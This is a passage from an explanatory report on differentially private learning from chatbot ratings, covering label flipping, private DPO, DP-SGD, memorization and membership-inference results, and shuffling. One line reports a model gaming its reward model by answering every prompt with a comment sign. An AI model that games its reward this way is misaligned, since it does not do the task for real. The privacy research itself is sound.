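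A company can join the register without revealing its ε, because the lowest of the three tiers in OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers* requires only basic facts, such as who holds the data and what it is for. The second tier also requires the ε and the unit of protection. A higher tier requires more disclosure but not better privacy, and under Howarth's plan an editorial board would check whether entries are complete without judging the quality of the systems. Such a register would have helped Tang and colleagues find Apple's stated values, but they would still have had to reverse-engineer macOS to learn whether the software matched them.

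NIST's 2025 guidance on judging differential privacy claims gives no single number for deciding whether a budget is too generous. In it, Near and Darais organize the things to check into a pyramid and list common mistakes that can weaken a guarantee in practice. They advise protecting everything a user contributes, which is a higher standard than Apple's protection of one report at a time. When NIST (2025) announced the final version, Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Dwork told Harvard SEAS that using differential privacy is always a policy decision, not a technical one, but that general audiences always ask first how to choose epsilon.

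## Can noise be added to the rating itself?

A user's device can randomly flip some thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before sending them. A developer who knows how often this happens can still train a good reward model. At ε = 1, that takes about five times as many ratings if likes and dislikes are equally common, and hundreds of times as many if the signal is as rare as the hearts on Meta's assistant. But the noise hides only the rating, and the developer still needs the text.

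### Flipping ratings and correcting for it

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard formula for turning the gap between two replies' scores into the chance that someone prefers one of them. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) worked out how to fit this model when the developer never sees the true choices. Each device reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite one with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, q is about 27%.

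If the developer ignored the flipping, the reward model's scores would be too close together. Suppose one reply leads another by three points, so 95% of people prefer it. After the flipping, only 71% of reports favor it, which looks like a lead of 0.9 points. Even a reply that everybody preferred would seem to lead by only one point.

The developer can correct for this during training. Ordinary training minimizes a penalty, ℓ(y), which is large when the model gave the label y a low probability. Chowdhury and colleagues use this penalty instead:

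corrected penalty = (1 − q) · ℓ(reported label) − q · ℓ(opposite label)

If a user's true label is y, the device reports y with probability 1 − q, and the penalty is (1 − q)ℓ(y) − qℓ(not y). With probability q it reports the opposite, and the penalty is (1 − q)ℓ(not y) − qℓ(y). When the two penalties are averaged, weighted by their probabilities, the ℓ(not y) terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2q)ℓ(y). So on average the developer minimizes the same penalty as with true labels, scaled down to 46% of its size at ε = 1, although any single report can still push the model in the wrong direction.

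A simpler option is to build the flipping into the prediction. If the model assigns a label probability p, the chance that the report gives that label is (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), and the developer fits this number to the reports. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that this works well, but their proof covers only fairly large ε. Weng, He and Zhou later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) that it is close to the best possible at any ε.

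### What the bounds say

To prove how accurate the result is, Chowdhury and colleagues assume a simple reward model. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and reply into d numbers, and the reward model learns one weight for each. With n ratings, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most about

C · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · √(d/n)

where C does not depend on ε or n. They also prove that no other local method can do much better. At ε = 1 the middle factor is 2.16. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, the developer needs 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many ratings to make up for the noise.

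Central label DP causes much less extra error than the local method. The trusted party adds one random term to the whole training objective instead of randomizing every label. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error is √d/(εn). A hundred times as many ratings would cut it by a factor of 100, but would cut the local method's extra error only by a factor of 10. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial ratings, the methods ranked as expected, with the local one least accurate.

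Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, likewise add noise only while training the reward model and find that privacy adds a separate term to the error. Training the chatbot on the reward model's scores then requires no further noise.

These formulas are more useful for showing how the error changes than for predicting its size. C grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so a developer couldn't use the bound to predict how well a particular chatbot would perform.

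The method also works when people pick the best of several replies, but the noise increases with the number of options. With K replies, the device reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). At ε = 1, this probability is 73% for two replies and 40% for five.

### Tests on language models

To limit how far a chatbot can go in pursuit of high scores, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much its replies differ from those of the original model. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, for a fixed ε, the chatbot's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In earlier results without the penalty, the shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√n, although it was measured differently.

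The flipping reduces the effective number of ratings from n to

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

At ε = 1, each noisy rating is therefore worth about 21% of a true one, which is the factor of 4.7 again.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 38,821 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They flipped some of the labels at random, trained a reward model in a way that accounted for the flip rate, and used it to train the chatbot. The middle column of the table applies the formula above to their data.

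| Training | Equivalent number of true labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference labels | 0 | 53.8% |
| Flipped labels, ε = 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| Flipped labels, ε = 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| Flipped labels, ε = 2 | 22,500 | 60.7% |
| True labels, different method | 38,821 | 70.4% |

At ε = 0.1 the ratings were useless, as expected from 97 comparisons. The gain at ε = 0.5 is small enough to be chance, since the test set had only 2,313 comparisons. The gain at ε = 2 looks real. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the noise, because the last row used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues did not report running their own method with true labels.

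*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its method, PrivDPO, randomly rescales each example's effect on the model, and sometimes reverses it, so that the effects are right on average. The resulting update is algebraically identical to flipping the label, applying Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, and dividing by 1 − 2q, although Jiang and colleagues present PrivDPO as an alternative to flipping labels. They compare it with flipped labels that they did not correct, so their experiments mostly measure the effect of the correction.

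The table shows how often each model favored the reply that people had preferred, on a public dataset of 161,000 dialogues. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | ε = 0.5, uncorrected | ε = 0.5, corrected | ε = 1, uncorrected | ε = 1, corrected | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

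At ε = 1, the corrected models lost only one to three points. Repeated runs varied by about one point, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The size of the dataset helps explain the small loss, since 161,000 noisy labels at ε = 1 are still worth about 34,000 true ones. The correction mattered most for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. At ε = 0.5, that model scored 65.2% with the correction and 55.5% without it.

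Jiang and colleagues also tested whether someone could recover people's choices from the finished model. After ordinary DPO, an attacker's guesses improved by 7 to 10 percentage points more on the training examples than on new ones. With PrivDPO, the difference was about one point or less. So a model trained on true preferences leaks some of them, and adding noise prevents most of this leakage.

In PrivDPO the developer holds the true labels and adds the noise during training. Because flipping gives the same update, a phone could add the noise instead. The developer could then reuse the noisy label in any number of training rounds without further privacy loss, whereas PrivDPO draws new noise each round, so its privacy losses add up. The developer also couldn't leak the true labels by mistake in another step. For example, DPO often follows a warm-up stage that trains only on the preferred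 replies, which would reveal the true labels. Jiang and colleagues had to change that stage to train equally on both replies.

Flipping also did better than adding noise to every training step in Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, which trained models to predict answers to the World Values Survey. Flipping had the lowest error at most values of ε. But at ε = 9, fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels would flip on average, so we should expect the result to match the ordinary model there. The labels were group medians rather than one person's answers, and each survey question appeared in 20 rewordings with the same label. If the software flipped each copy separately, much of the noise would average out.

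### Many ratings from one person

All of these values of ε are for protecting a single rating. User-level protection requires dividing a fixed total ε among all of a user's ratings, which leaves very little to learn from when there are many.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, had 1,800 users with 50 ratings each. Keeping each user's total at ε = 8 would limit each rating to ε = 0.16, so 46% of the labels would flip. By the formula for effective sample size, the 90,000 ratings would then be as informative as about 570 ratings without added noise. With a total of ε = 3, they would be as informative as about 80.

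Zhang and colleagues propose a central method, AUP-RLHF. The trusted party calculates how each of a user's ratings would change the reward model and averages those changes. Most users' averages lie close together. The method drops the outliers and adds just enough noise to hide any one of the remaining users. Averages over more ratings lie closer together, so the noise can shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of ratings per user. With flipping, the error grows with √m.

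That works better in practice, but not at every privacy level. In the experiment, GPT-4 compared summaries from a trained Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, with those from the same model before it had learned from any ratings. The trained model won 63% of the comparisons at ε = 8 but only 39% at ε = 3. Every other private method also fell below 50% at ε = 3, so the developer would have done better to ignore the ratings. A chatbot company has far more than 1,800 users, which would help a great deal. The method also needs less noise when the same number of ratings comes from more people, each giving fewer.

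### When ratings are rare

Hearts are harder to protect than comparisons because users rarely leave them. If a device sent a report only when its user left a heart, sending the report would reveal the heart, whatever the report contained. So the device has to send a report for every message, including the 99.9% that get no heart.

At ε = 1, a million messages would produce about 269,000 reports of a heart, of which only about 730 would be real. The developer can still estimate the total, but with a large error. If the true share of hearts is t and there are n reports, the corrected estimate has a variance of

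[t(1 − t) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²] / n

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the second comes from the flipping. At ε = 1, the second term is 0.92. When half of the ratings are positive, the first term is 0.25, so the noise raises the total from 0.25 to 1.17, a factor of 4.7. When one message in 1,000 gets a heart, the first term is 0.001, and the noise raises the total by a factor of about 920.

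Consider the Meta version that earned 28% more hearts, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. To detect a difference of 0.00028 at two standard errors, the test needs

n = 4(V₁ + V₂) / 0.00028²

messages per version, where V₁ and V₂ are the bracketed terms for the two versions. Without noise, V₁ + V₂ is about 0.0023 and n is about 116,000. At ε = 1, V₁ + V₂ is about 1.84 and n is about 94 million. Meta's test had about a million messages per version. For the version that earned 9.7% more hearts, the noisy test would need about 780 million.

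| ε | Labels flipped | Data needed for balanced ratings | Messages per version to detect 28% more hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0% | 1× | 116,000 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.001× | 150,000 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.08× | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7× | 19 million |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7× | 94 million |
| 0.5 | 38% | 17× | 400 million |

These figures are calculated as if messages were independent. Two standard errors is also a lenient standard, because a test of this size would miss a real 28% rise about half the time. In addition, ε applies to each message separately, so someone who sends 20 messages a day at ε = 1 could use up a privacy budget of 20 every day.

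A better method would have each device report once a day whether its user left any hearts. If people sent 20 messages a day and left hearts independently, about 2% of the daily reports would be yes, and the test would need only about 250,000 reports per version. Those reports would cover five million messages instead of 94 million, with a twentieth of the privacy loss. Real hearts probably cluster among a few enthusiastic users, which would make the improvement smaller.

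Daily answers can't train a reward model, because training requires knowing which reply got the heart. Noisy reports on single messages wouldn't work well either. Meta raised the share of hearts in its training data to 10% by selecting replies that had them. Selecting replies with a noisy report of a heart would raise the share only from 0.1% to 0.27%.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings avoid much of this problem if users accept a weaker privacy promise. The device can send reports only for replies the user rates, and randomly flip some of the ratings before sending them. The company then learns that the user rated a reply, but can't be certain whether the rating was up or down.

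### False reports

Adding noise on the device also makes a count easier to distort. To cancel out the flipping, the developer has to give each report extra weight. At ε = 1, a reported like counts as 1.58 likes and a reported dislike as −0.58. Honest reports then average 1 for people who liked the reply and 0 for people who didn't. But altered software that skips the randomization and always reports a like adds 1.58 every time.

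One false report can change the total by at most (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), the difference between the two weights. This maximum is 1 without noise, 1.04 at ε = 4, 2.16 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy makes the total easier to manipulate.

False ratings do more harm if they are introduced after the noise than before it. Someone who presses thumbs-up on a bad reply in an unaltered app has no extra influence, because the app still flips the rating 27% of the time. Weng and colleagues prove that if a share α of the training labels is false, the resulting error is proportional to α when the false labels come before the noise, and to α(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) when they come after it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) also finds that false labels do more harm after the noise, both for reward models and for DPO. *SquareχPO*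 (2025) notes that under central DP, false labels can only come before the noise.

Collecting more honest ratings doesn't remove this error, since it depends on the share of reports that are false. The developer can't easily spot false reports, because they look just like honest ones that the device flipped.

Still, each report is a single bit, so its influence has a fixed limit. A developer can keep that limit low by avoiding very small values of ε, and can accept only a few reports from each account. Capping reports per account is harder if the company also protects users by stripping identifiers from reports, as Apple says it does, because it can't easily count how many came from one person.

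### The text stays readable

Chowdhury and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, assume that the prompts are public. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only the preference is not enough when the prompts or replies are sensitive. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also objects to partial protection, because an attacker could infer sensitive facts from the unprotected prompts.

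The developer would receive the unaltered conversation of Dana Reyes, the Latin teacher who asked about ibuprofen, including the details about the school, the fencing team and the kidney transplant. Only the rating would be protected, by a 27% chance that the phone had flipped it.

The text can give away the rating too. If Dana's next message was "That's wrong, I told you about my kidney," anyone who read it would know what Dana thought of the reply. This does not count as a leak under label DP, which limits only what people can learn from the rating itself.

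The assumption does hold for simple counts, such as those in an A/B test, because the device sends no text.

It also holds when the developer chooses the prompts. A company could publish a set of questions about abortion or immigration, show volunteers two answers to each, and ask which they think is fairer. The questions and answers would be public, but flipping would protect the volunteers' choices, which could reveal their politics. The choices would probably also be fairly balanced, so at ε = 1 the company would need about five times as many as without noise. The company could use them to teach a chatbot a good deal about tone and fairness, but not to find out whether its advice to someone like Dana was useful.

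## Can a model train on rated conversations without revealing them?

A developer who trains on the text of rated conversations can add noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one of them. This protection matters more for models that train directly on rated replies, because they memorize many of them. Models that learn through a reward model memorize few. Training with added noise has worked on small models, though the loss of quality has ranged from slight to severe, and most experiments have protected individual conversations rather than everything a person wrote.

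### What models memorize

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example replies word for word. DPO also trains on example replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. With a reward model, the chatbot writes its own replies and learns only from their scores, so it has much less to copy.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these methods at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They had a language model write several thousand Python programs, trained other models on them, and gave each trained model the start of a program to see whether it would continue with the original text. A program counted as memorized if the output differed from the original by no more than a tenth of its characters and a control model that had never seen the program failed the same test. The control was there to exclude obvious continuations.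 Some programs contained invented file paths with a person's name, as a stand-in for personal information.

| Training method | Model | Programs memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Directly on preferences | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Directly on preferences | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

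The direct method was IPO, a close relative of DPO. It memorized about as many programs as fine-tuning did, but for some reason it leaked hardly any file paths. Almost none of the reward model's data leaked in tests on ordinary dialogue or with larger models, either.

The team tried to provoke leaks by weakening the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior. The model didn't reproduce any programs. It answered every prompt with the # sign that opens a Python comment, probably because the reward model had learned to favor comments.

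Reinforcement learning also uses the prompts, and models memorized fewer than 1% of those. But reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model has already memorized. One model had memorized 319 programs during fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning on other data it could still reproduce 43% to 47% of them. A developer who first fine-tunes a chatbot on highly rated conversations and then switches to a reward model may therefore leak conversations from the first stage.

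The figures for reinforcement learning may also be too low. Barbero, Gu and colleagues estimate in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that comparing characters misses at least nine in ten of the near copies a model produces. For example, one model repeated an arithmetic question from its training data but changed the multiple-choice options. The two versions were 70% similar by characters and 99% similar by meaning. A copy of a medical history with one dose changed would reveal just as much as an exact copy.

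They also tested a math model trained with reinforcement learning. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it produced questions, some of which matched its training questions word for word. Comparing questions by meaning can overcount leaked questions, though, since a model may invent a standard algebra problem that happens to resemble one in the data. The attacker also needs to control the formatting, which users of commercial chatbots normally can't do.

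### Detecting whether a conversation was in the data

A model can reveal that it was trained on a conversation even if it never reproduces the text. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, using pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where votes show which answer people preferred. Their attack compares how likely the trained model and the original model are to write each answer. If the likelihood of the preferred answer rose much more than that of the rejected one, the pair was probably in the training data.

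The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training pair above a random unused pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the attack scored 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after training through a reward model. Training through a reward model also produced replies with a higher average reward, so the safer method did not reduce quality here.

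DPO leaked much less on an easier task, writing positive film reviews, where the attack on the same model scored 0.56. Feng and colleagues think large models could already do this and so had little left to memorize. The attack on smaller models scored up to 0.77. In all these tests the attacker had the original model for comparison, which is realistic for open models but not for ChatGPT.

There is also some evidence from real chats. Tulu 3, an open model, was trained partly on conversations from WildChat. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for signs that would separate those conversations from others in WildChat. They scored at most 0.605, which is a weak signal given full access to the model's internals. In a separate experiment, though, they found that reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior on its training problems without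 making the text of the solutions more probable. An attack that uses only probabilities could miss this change.

Attacks are also improving. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look at where a fine-tuned model predicts the wrong next word but still gives the right word more probability than the original model did. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuned models are substantially riskier than researchers had thought. Learning through a reward model is clearly the safer choice, but only judging by the attacks tried so far. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including future ones.

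### How private training works

A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce a penalty. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which tells the developer how to change each parameter to reduce the penalty. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and takes a small step. The standard private version, DP-SGD, changes the procedure as follows:

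1. Draw a random batch of conversations.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each conversation.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
6. Record how much of the privacy budget the step used, and stop when the budget runs out.

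If gᵢ is the gradient of conversation i, B the batch size and η the step size, the update is

new parameters = old parameters − (η/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length, and the noise in each position has a standard deviation of σC.

Suppose C is 1 and the gradient from Dana Reyes's conversation about ibuprofen has a length of 8. Clipping shrinks it to a length of 1, so Dana's conversation can change the total by at most 1, however unusual it is. If σ is also 1, the noise in the direction of Dana's gradient is typically as large as Dana's contribution, so the update reveals little about whether the conversation was in the batch.

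The developer adds this noise to every parameter, so its total length is about σC√d for d parameters. If σ and C are both 1, that is about 45 for 2,000 parameters and 1,000 for a million. The clipped gradients of 1,000 conversations then add up to a length of at most 1,000, and usually far less because they point in different directions. Training can still work because noise from different steps partly cancels out, but researchers have good reason to train as few parameters as possible. Many use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.

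Each training step adds to the privacy loss, but choosing batches at random keeps the total down. A conversation with a 1% chance of entering each batch is left out of about 99 steps in 100, and an observer doesn't know which ones. The developer chooses a limit ε on the total privacy loss and a number of steps, and software calculates how much noise to add.

After training, people can query the model as often as they like without using up more of the privacy budget. This is because of the post-processing rule, under which nothing anyone does with a private result can weaken its guarantee unless they go back to the original data.

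*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to stop models from repeating personal information. In the main tests, differential privacy reduced leaks the most and lowered accuracy only slightly, though no method stopped leaks completely.

### Where to add the noise

Users' data can enter a training pipeline in three places. The developer may fine-tune a chatbot on good replies, train a reward model on ratings, and then use people's prompts for reinforcement learning, which produces the final chatbot, or policy. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) built the first differential privacy framework for this process, adding noise in all three stages.

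They divided the data into three parts, one for each stage, and assumed that each user appeared in only one. Removing a user then affects only one stage, so if each stage has a privacy budget of ε, the whole pipeline does too. If a user appears in all three, the total can reach 3ε. A rated conversation could be useful in every stage, since it contains a reply to imitate, a rating and a prompt. To keep the total at ε, the developer would have to use it in only one stage or divide the budget among the stages.

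Noise has to be added when training the reward model as well as in the last stage, even though only the final chatbot is public. Otherwise, each conversation the reward model trained on can affect the scores in every batch of reinforcement learning. The ε calculated for the last stage would then be wrong, because the calculation assumes that a conversation affects only the batches that include it.

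Cho and Sun add noise only to the reward model and use no private data in later stages. Under the post-processing rule, the reward model's privacy guarantee then also covers the final chatbot. In their experiment, a public chatbot writes several replies to each new prompt, and the private reward model picks the best. A developer could also use the reward model for reinforcement learning, as long as the prompts were public or written for the purpose.

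The starting chatbot also has to be safe. If the developer had already fine-tuned it on users' conversations without adding noise, a private reward model would not protect those conversations. Pappu and colleagues' work with 319 programs suggests that later training may not remove what the chatbot has memorized.

Reward models also suit private training because their gradients can have a fixed maximum length. Cho and Sun freeze a language model that turns a prompt and reply into a list of features, φ, and train only one weight per feature. The gradient for a pair of replies is then

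α · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)), with α between 0 and 1

up to its sign. If no feature list is longer than L, no gradient can be longer than 2L. The developer can set C to 2L, and clipping never removes anything. When the developer trains the chatbot itself, the gradient involves dividing by the probability of a reply, which can be close to zero. Some gradients are then enormous, and clipping them distorts what the model learns.

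But picking the best of several replies has limits. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, a user asks for a chief executive's phone number. With two or four candidate replies, the reward model selected one with an invented number, but with eight it selected a refusal. Writing eight replies takes about eight times as much computing as writing one, and the reward model still can't select an answer the chatbot never writes.

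### What the noise costs

Wu and colleagues tested their framework on versions of GPT-2, which were small and already old. In one task, the models had to write positive film reviews. An existing program judged the reviews, so this task used no human ratings. In the other, the models had to summarize Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on 179,000 human comparisons judged the summaries.

In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used larger models, including LLaMA-8B (eight billion parameters). They replaced the basic update in DP-SGD with a noisy version of AdamW, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter. The table shows average reward scores, which are comparable only within a task because each task has its own scoring model.

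| Model and task | Before private training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, film reviews (Wu) | −0.24 | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.32 |
| GPT-2 Medium, summaries (Wu) | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large, summaries (Wu) | −0.06 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| LLaMA-8B with DPO, following instructions (Chen) | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.87 |

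At ε = 4, GPT-2 Large kept about 97% of the improvement on film reviews. On summaries, which depended on human ratings, it kept 72%, and GPT-2 Medium kept only 49%. At ε = 1, the strictest setting, all three sizes of GPT-2 scored lower after reinforcement learning than after private fine-tuning alone, so the developer would have done better to skip the ratings.

Wu and colleagues also set δ to one divided by the number of records. Near and Darais warn that at this level the guarantee might allow a procedure to publish someone's whole record. Wu and colleagues say a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

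Chen and colleagues' results are harder to trust. Their model did worse at ε = 1 than with no private training, which is plausible because heavy noise can damage a model, but at ε = 3 it did slightly better than without noise. They scored only 300 prompts, and the paper gives different figures for the same result in its text and its table. It also describes two ways of calculating the privacy loss. The largest model in any of these three studies is LLaMA-8B, so there is little reliable evidence about models as capable as today's commercial chatbots.

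Cho and Sun trained their reward model on 32,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, using the features of Gemma-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter model. The reward model matched people's preferences 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, while guessing would score 50%. A chatbot trained with noisy DPO scored about 52%, and one trained with noise in both the reward model and reinforcement learning scored about 53%.

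Those chatbots may be better than their scores suggest. Cho and Sun based the scores on the total probability each chatbot gave a reply, which tends to be lower for longer replies regardless of quality.

The noise was probably not the main problem, though the main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained without it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Cho and Sun's formula gives an ordinary error proportional to d/n for n pairs and a privacy error proportional to d/(n²ε²). The privacy error is therefore 1/(nε²) times the ordinary one, or 1/8,000 for 32,000 pairs at ε = 0.5. The constants could make that ratio much larger, but accuracy barely improved when ε quadrupled. Cho and Sun think the frozen features limited accuracy, since less noise doesn't help a reward model learn anything those features leave out.

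In simulations, the advantage of a private reward model depended on how strongly the developer penalized changes from the original policy. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty, the private reward model achieved 57% of the possible improvement, while both methods that added noise to the policy did worse than no training. With weaker penalties, noisy DPO did about as well as the private reward model, and sometimes better when there were only 100 comparisons.

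### One conversation or one person

All three groups protect a single record. If Dana had rated 30 conversations about life after a kidney transplant, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each conversation could add up to ε = 30 for Dana in the worst case. Removing one conversation can change the probability that training produces a given model by up to a factor of e, so removing all 30 can change it by up to a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

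The second parameter, δ, grows as well. For k conversations it can reach

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the value Cho and Sun use, the combined δ passes 1 at the thirteenth conversation. A guarantee with a δ of 1 or more provides no protection, because every procedure satisfies it. More careful accounting for this kind of noise gives lower totals, and actual leaks may be far smaller. But 30 conversations about the same illness push the model in similar directions, so noise that hides one conversation may not hide the pattern they share.

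To protect a whole person, the developer can average the gradients from that person's conversations, clip the result, and add noise based on the number of users. Suppose 50,000 people contribute 20 conversations each. One conversation can change the average over the million conversations by at most C/1,000,000, but one user can change the average over all users by up to C/50,000. At the same C and ε, the noise has to be 20 times larger relative to the average gradient.

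Averaging recovers some of this loss. If a person's conversations were as varied as those of strangers, their average gradient would be about √20 times shorter than one conversation's gradient. The developer could lower C by the same factor and need only about 4.5 times as much noise. Most people return to the same subjects and style, so the real figure is probably between 4.5 and 20.

The accuracy loss can be severe when there are few users. With 1,800 users and ε = 3, Zhang and colleagues' user-level method did worse than ignoring the ratings, even though it didn't have to protect the text.

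Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but require more computation. With 20 times as many users in each batch, the noise in the average update shrinks by a factor of 20, and each step takes about 20 times as much computation. Each user also appears in more batches, which offsets some of the noise reduction.

Memory is a problem even when the developer protects only single conversations. Private training has to clip each conversation's gradient separately, while ordinary training needs only the sum of the batch's gradients. For a model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes, and 1,000 take 16 terabytes. The developer can process the gradients in small groups, which is slower, or use LoRA to make them much smaller.

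A simpler solution is to accept only one rated conversation per user. Protecting that conversation then protects everything the user contributed to the training data. With a limit of three, a user's total privacy loss could reach 3ε. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that discarding each user's other rated conversations might do little harm to a very popular chatbot.

### What private training leaves exposed

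Even user-level DP doesn't protect a secret that many users share. Suppose 500 employees of a company each paste the same confidential price list into a chatbot and rate the reply. Removing any one employee's data would hardly change the trained model, so the model could learn the price list and repeat it to a competitor without violating the guarantee. If ε = 1 for each user, the worst-case bound for the whole group is ε = 500. The developer can look for repeated text and delete it, but prices that employees describe in their own words would be harder to find.

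Developers can also leak information through choices they make outside the private procedure. Wu and colleagues trained a second reward model without noise to grade their results. That is harmless if the grades stay inside the company. But if a developer used such grades to decide which version to release, the choice would depend on private conversations in a way the calculated ε doesn't cover.

The developer also still has a readable copy of Dana's chat, however small ε is, unless the gradient calculation runs on Dana's own device or a sealed server. That calculation requires the chat's text.

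## Can rated conversations be used without the developer seeing them?

Developers have four main ways to learn from data they can't read. They can combine reports from many people, train on users' own devices, process text inside sealed hardware, or write artificial messages and have users' devices report which ones most resemble real messages. Companies have used all four, but mostly on simpler data than rated conversations.

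All four also assume that the developer keeps no ordinary copy of the text. That is easy for a keyboard app, because the typing happens on the phone, but harder for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers.

### Mixing reports from many people

Google's Prochlo, the system its engineers proposed as a replacement for RAPPOR, puts an intermediary between users and the company. Bittau and colleagues divide the work into three steps:

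1. **Encode.** The device removes details the analysis doesn't need, adds noise if required, and encrypts the report in two layers. It also labels the report with a group, such as the app it concerns.
2. **Shuffle.** The intermediary opens the outer layer, which shows the group but not the contents. It deletes the IP address and arrival time, collects reports for perhaps a day, discards groups with too few reports, and forwards the rest in random order.
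3. **Analyze.** The company opens the inner layer and counts the reports. It can add more noise before it publishes the totals.

An intermediary that cheats on its own can learn who sends reports, how often and for which group. If it cooperates with the company, the two can match every report to its sender, and the only protection left is the noise the device added.

As long as the two stay separate, that noise can be very small. *DP-Cryptography* (Wagh, Machanavajjhala and colleagues, 2020) explains why by treating each noisy report as either the truth or a coin toss. At ε = 8, a device flips about one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 3,000, which is the same as replacing one in 1,500 with a coin toss. A million ratings then include about 670 coin tosses, and the number of thumbs-up among them typically varies by 13, so anyone who sees only the mixed batch can't tell whether a particular person's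 rating is in the total. Ten thousand ratings would include only about seven coin tosses, which hide very little.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, proved how fast the protection grows. If each of n devices uses a local ε₀, the mixed batch has a central ε of at most about

C · (1 − e^(−ε₀)) · √(e^(ε₀) · ln(1/δ) / n)

where C is a constant. A hundred times as many reports therefore make ε ten times smaller.

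Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) gives exact limits for ε₀ = 8. ENPA counted events such as COVID-19 exposure alerts shown on people's phones. The table gives its limits for δ = 0.000001 and the typical error if the reports were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The last column shows the error if devices had to reach the same ε by themselves, without mixing.

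| Reports | ε for the batch | Error in the count, with mixing | Error with local noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 6 | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.23 | 18 | 4,300 |
| 10 million | 0.07 | 58 | 45,000 |

With a million reports, mixing makes the count more than 200 times as accurate. The δ is rather high for that many reports, since it equals one divided by the number of people, the level Near and Darais warn about. But judging by how ENPA's limits change with δ, making δ a hundred times smaller would only raise ε from 0.23 to roughly 0.3, so the result hardly depends on δ.

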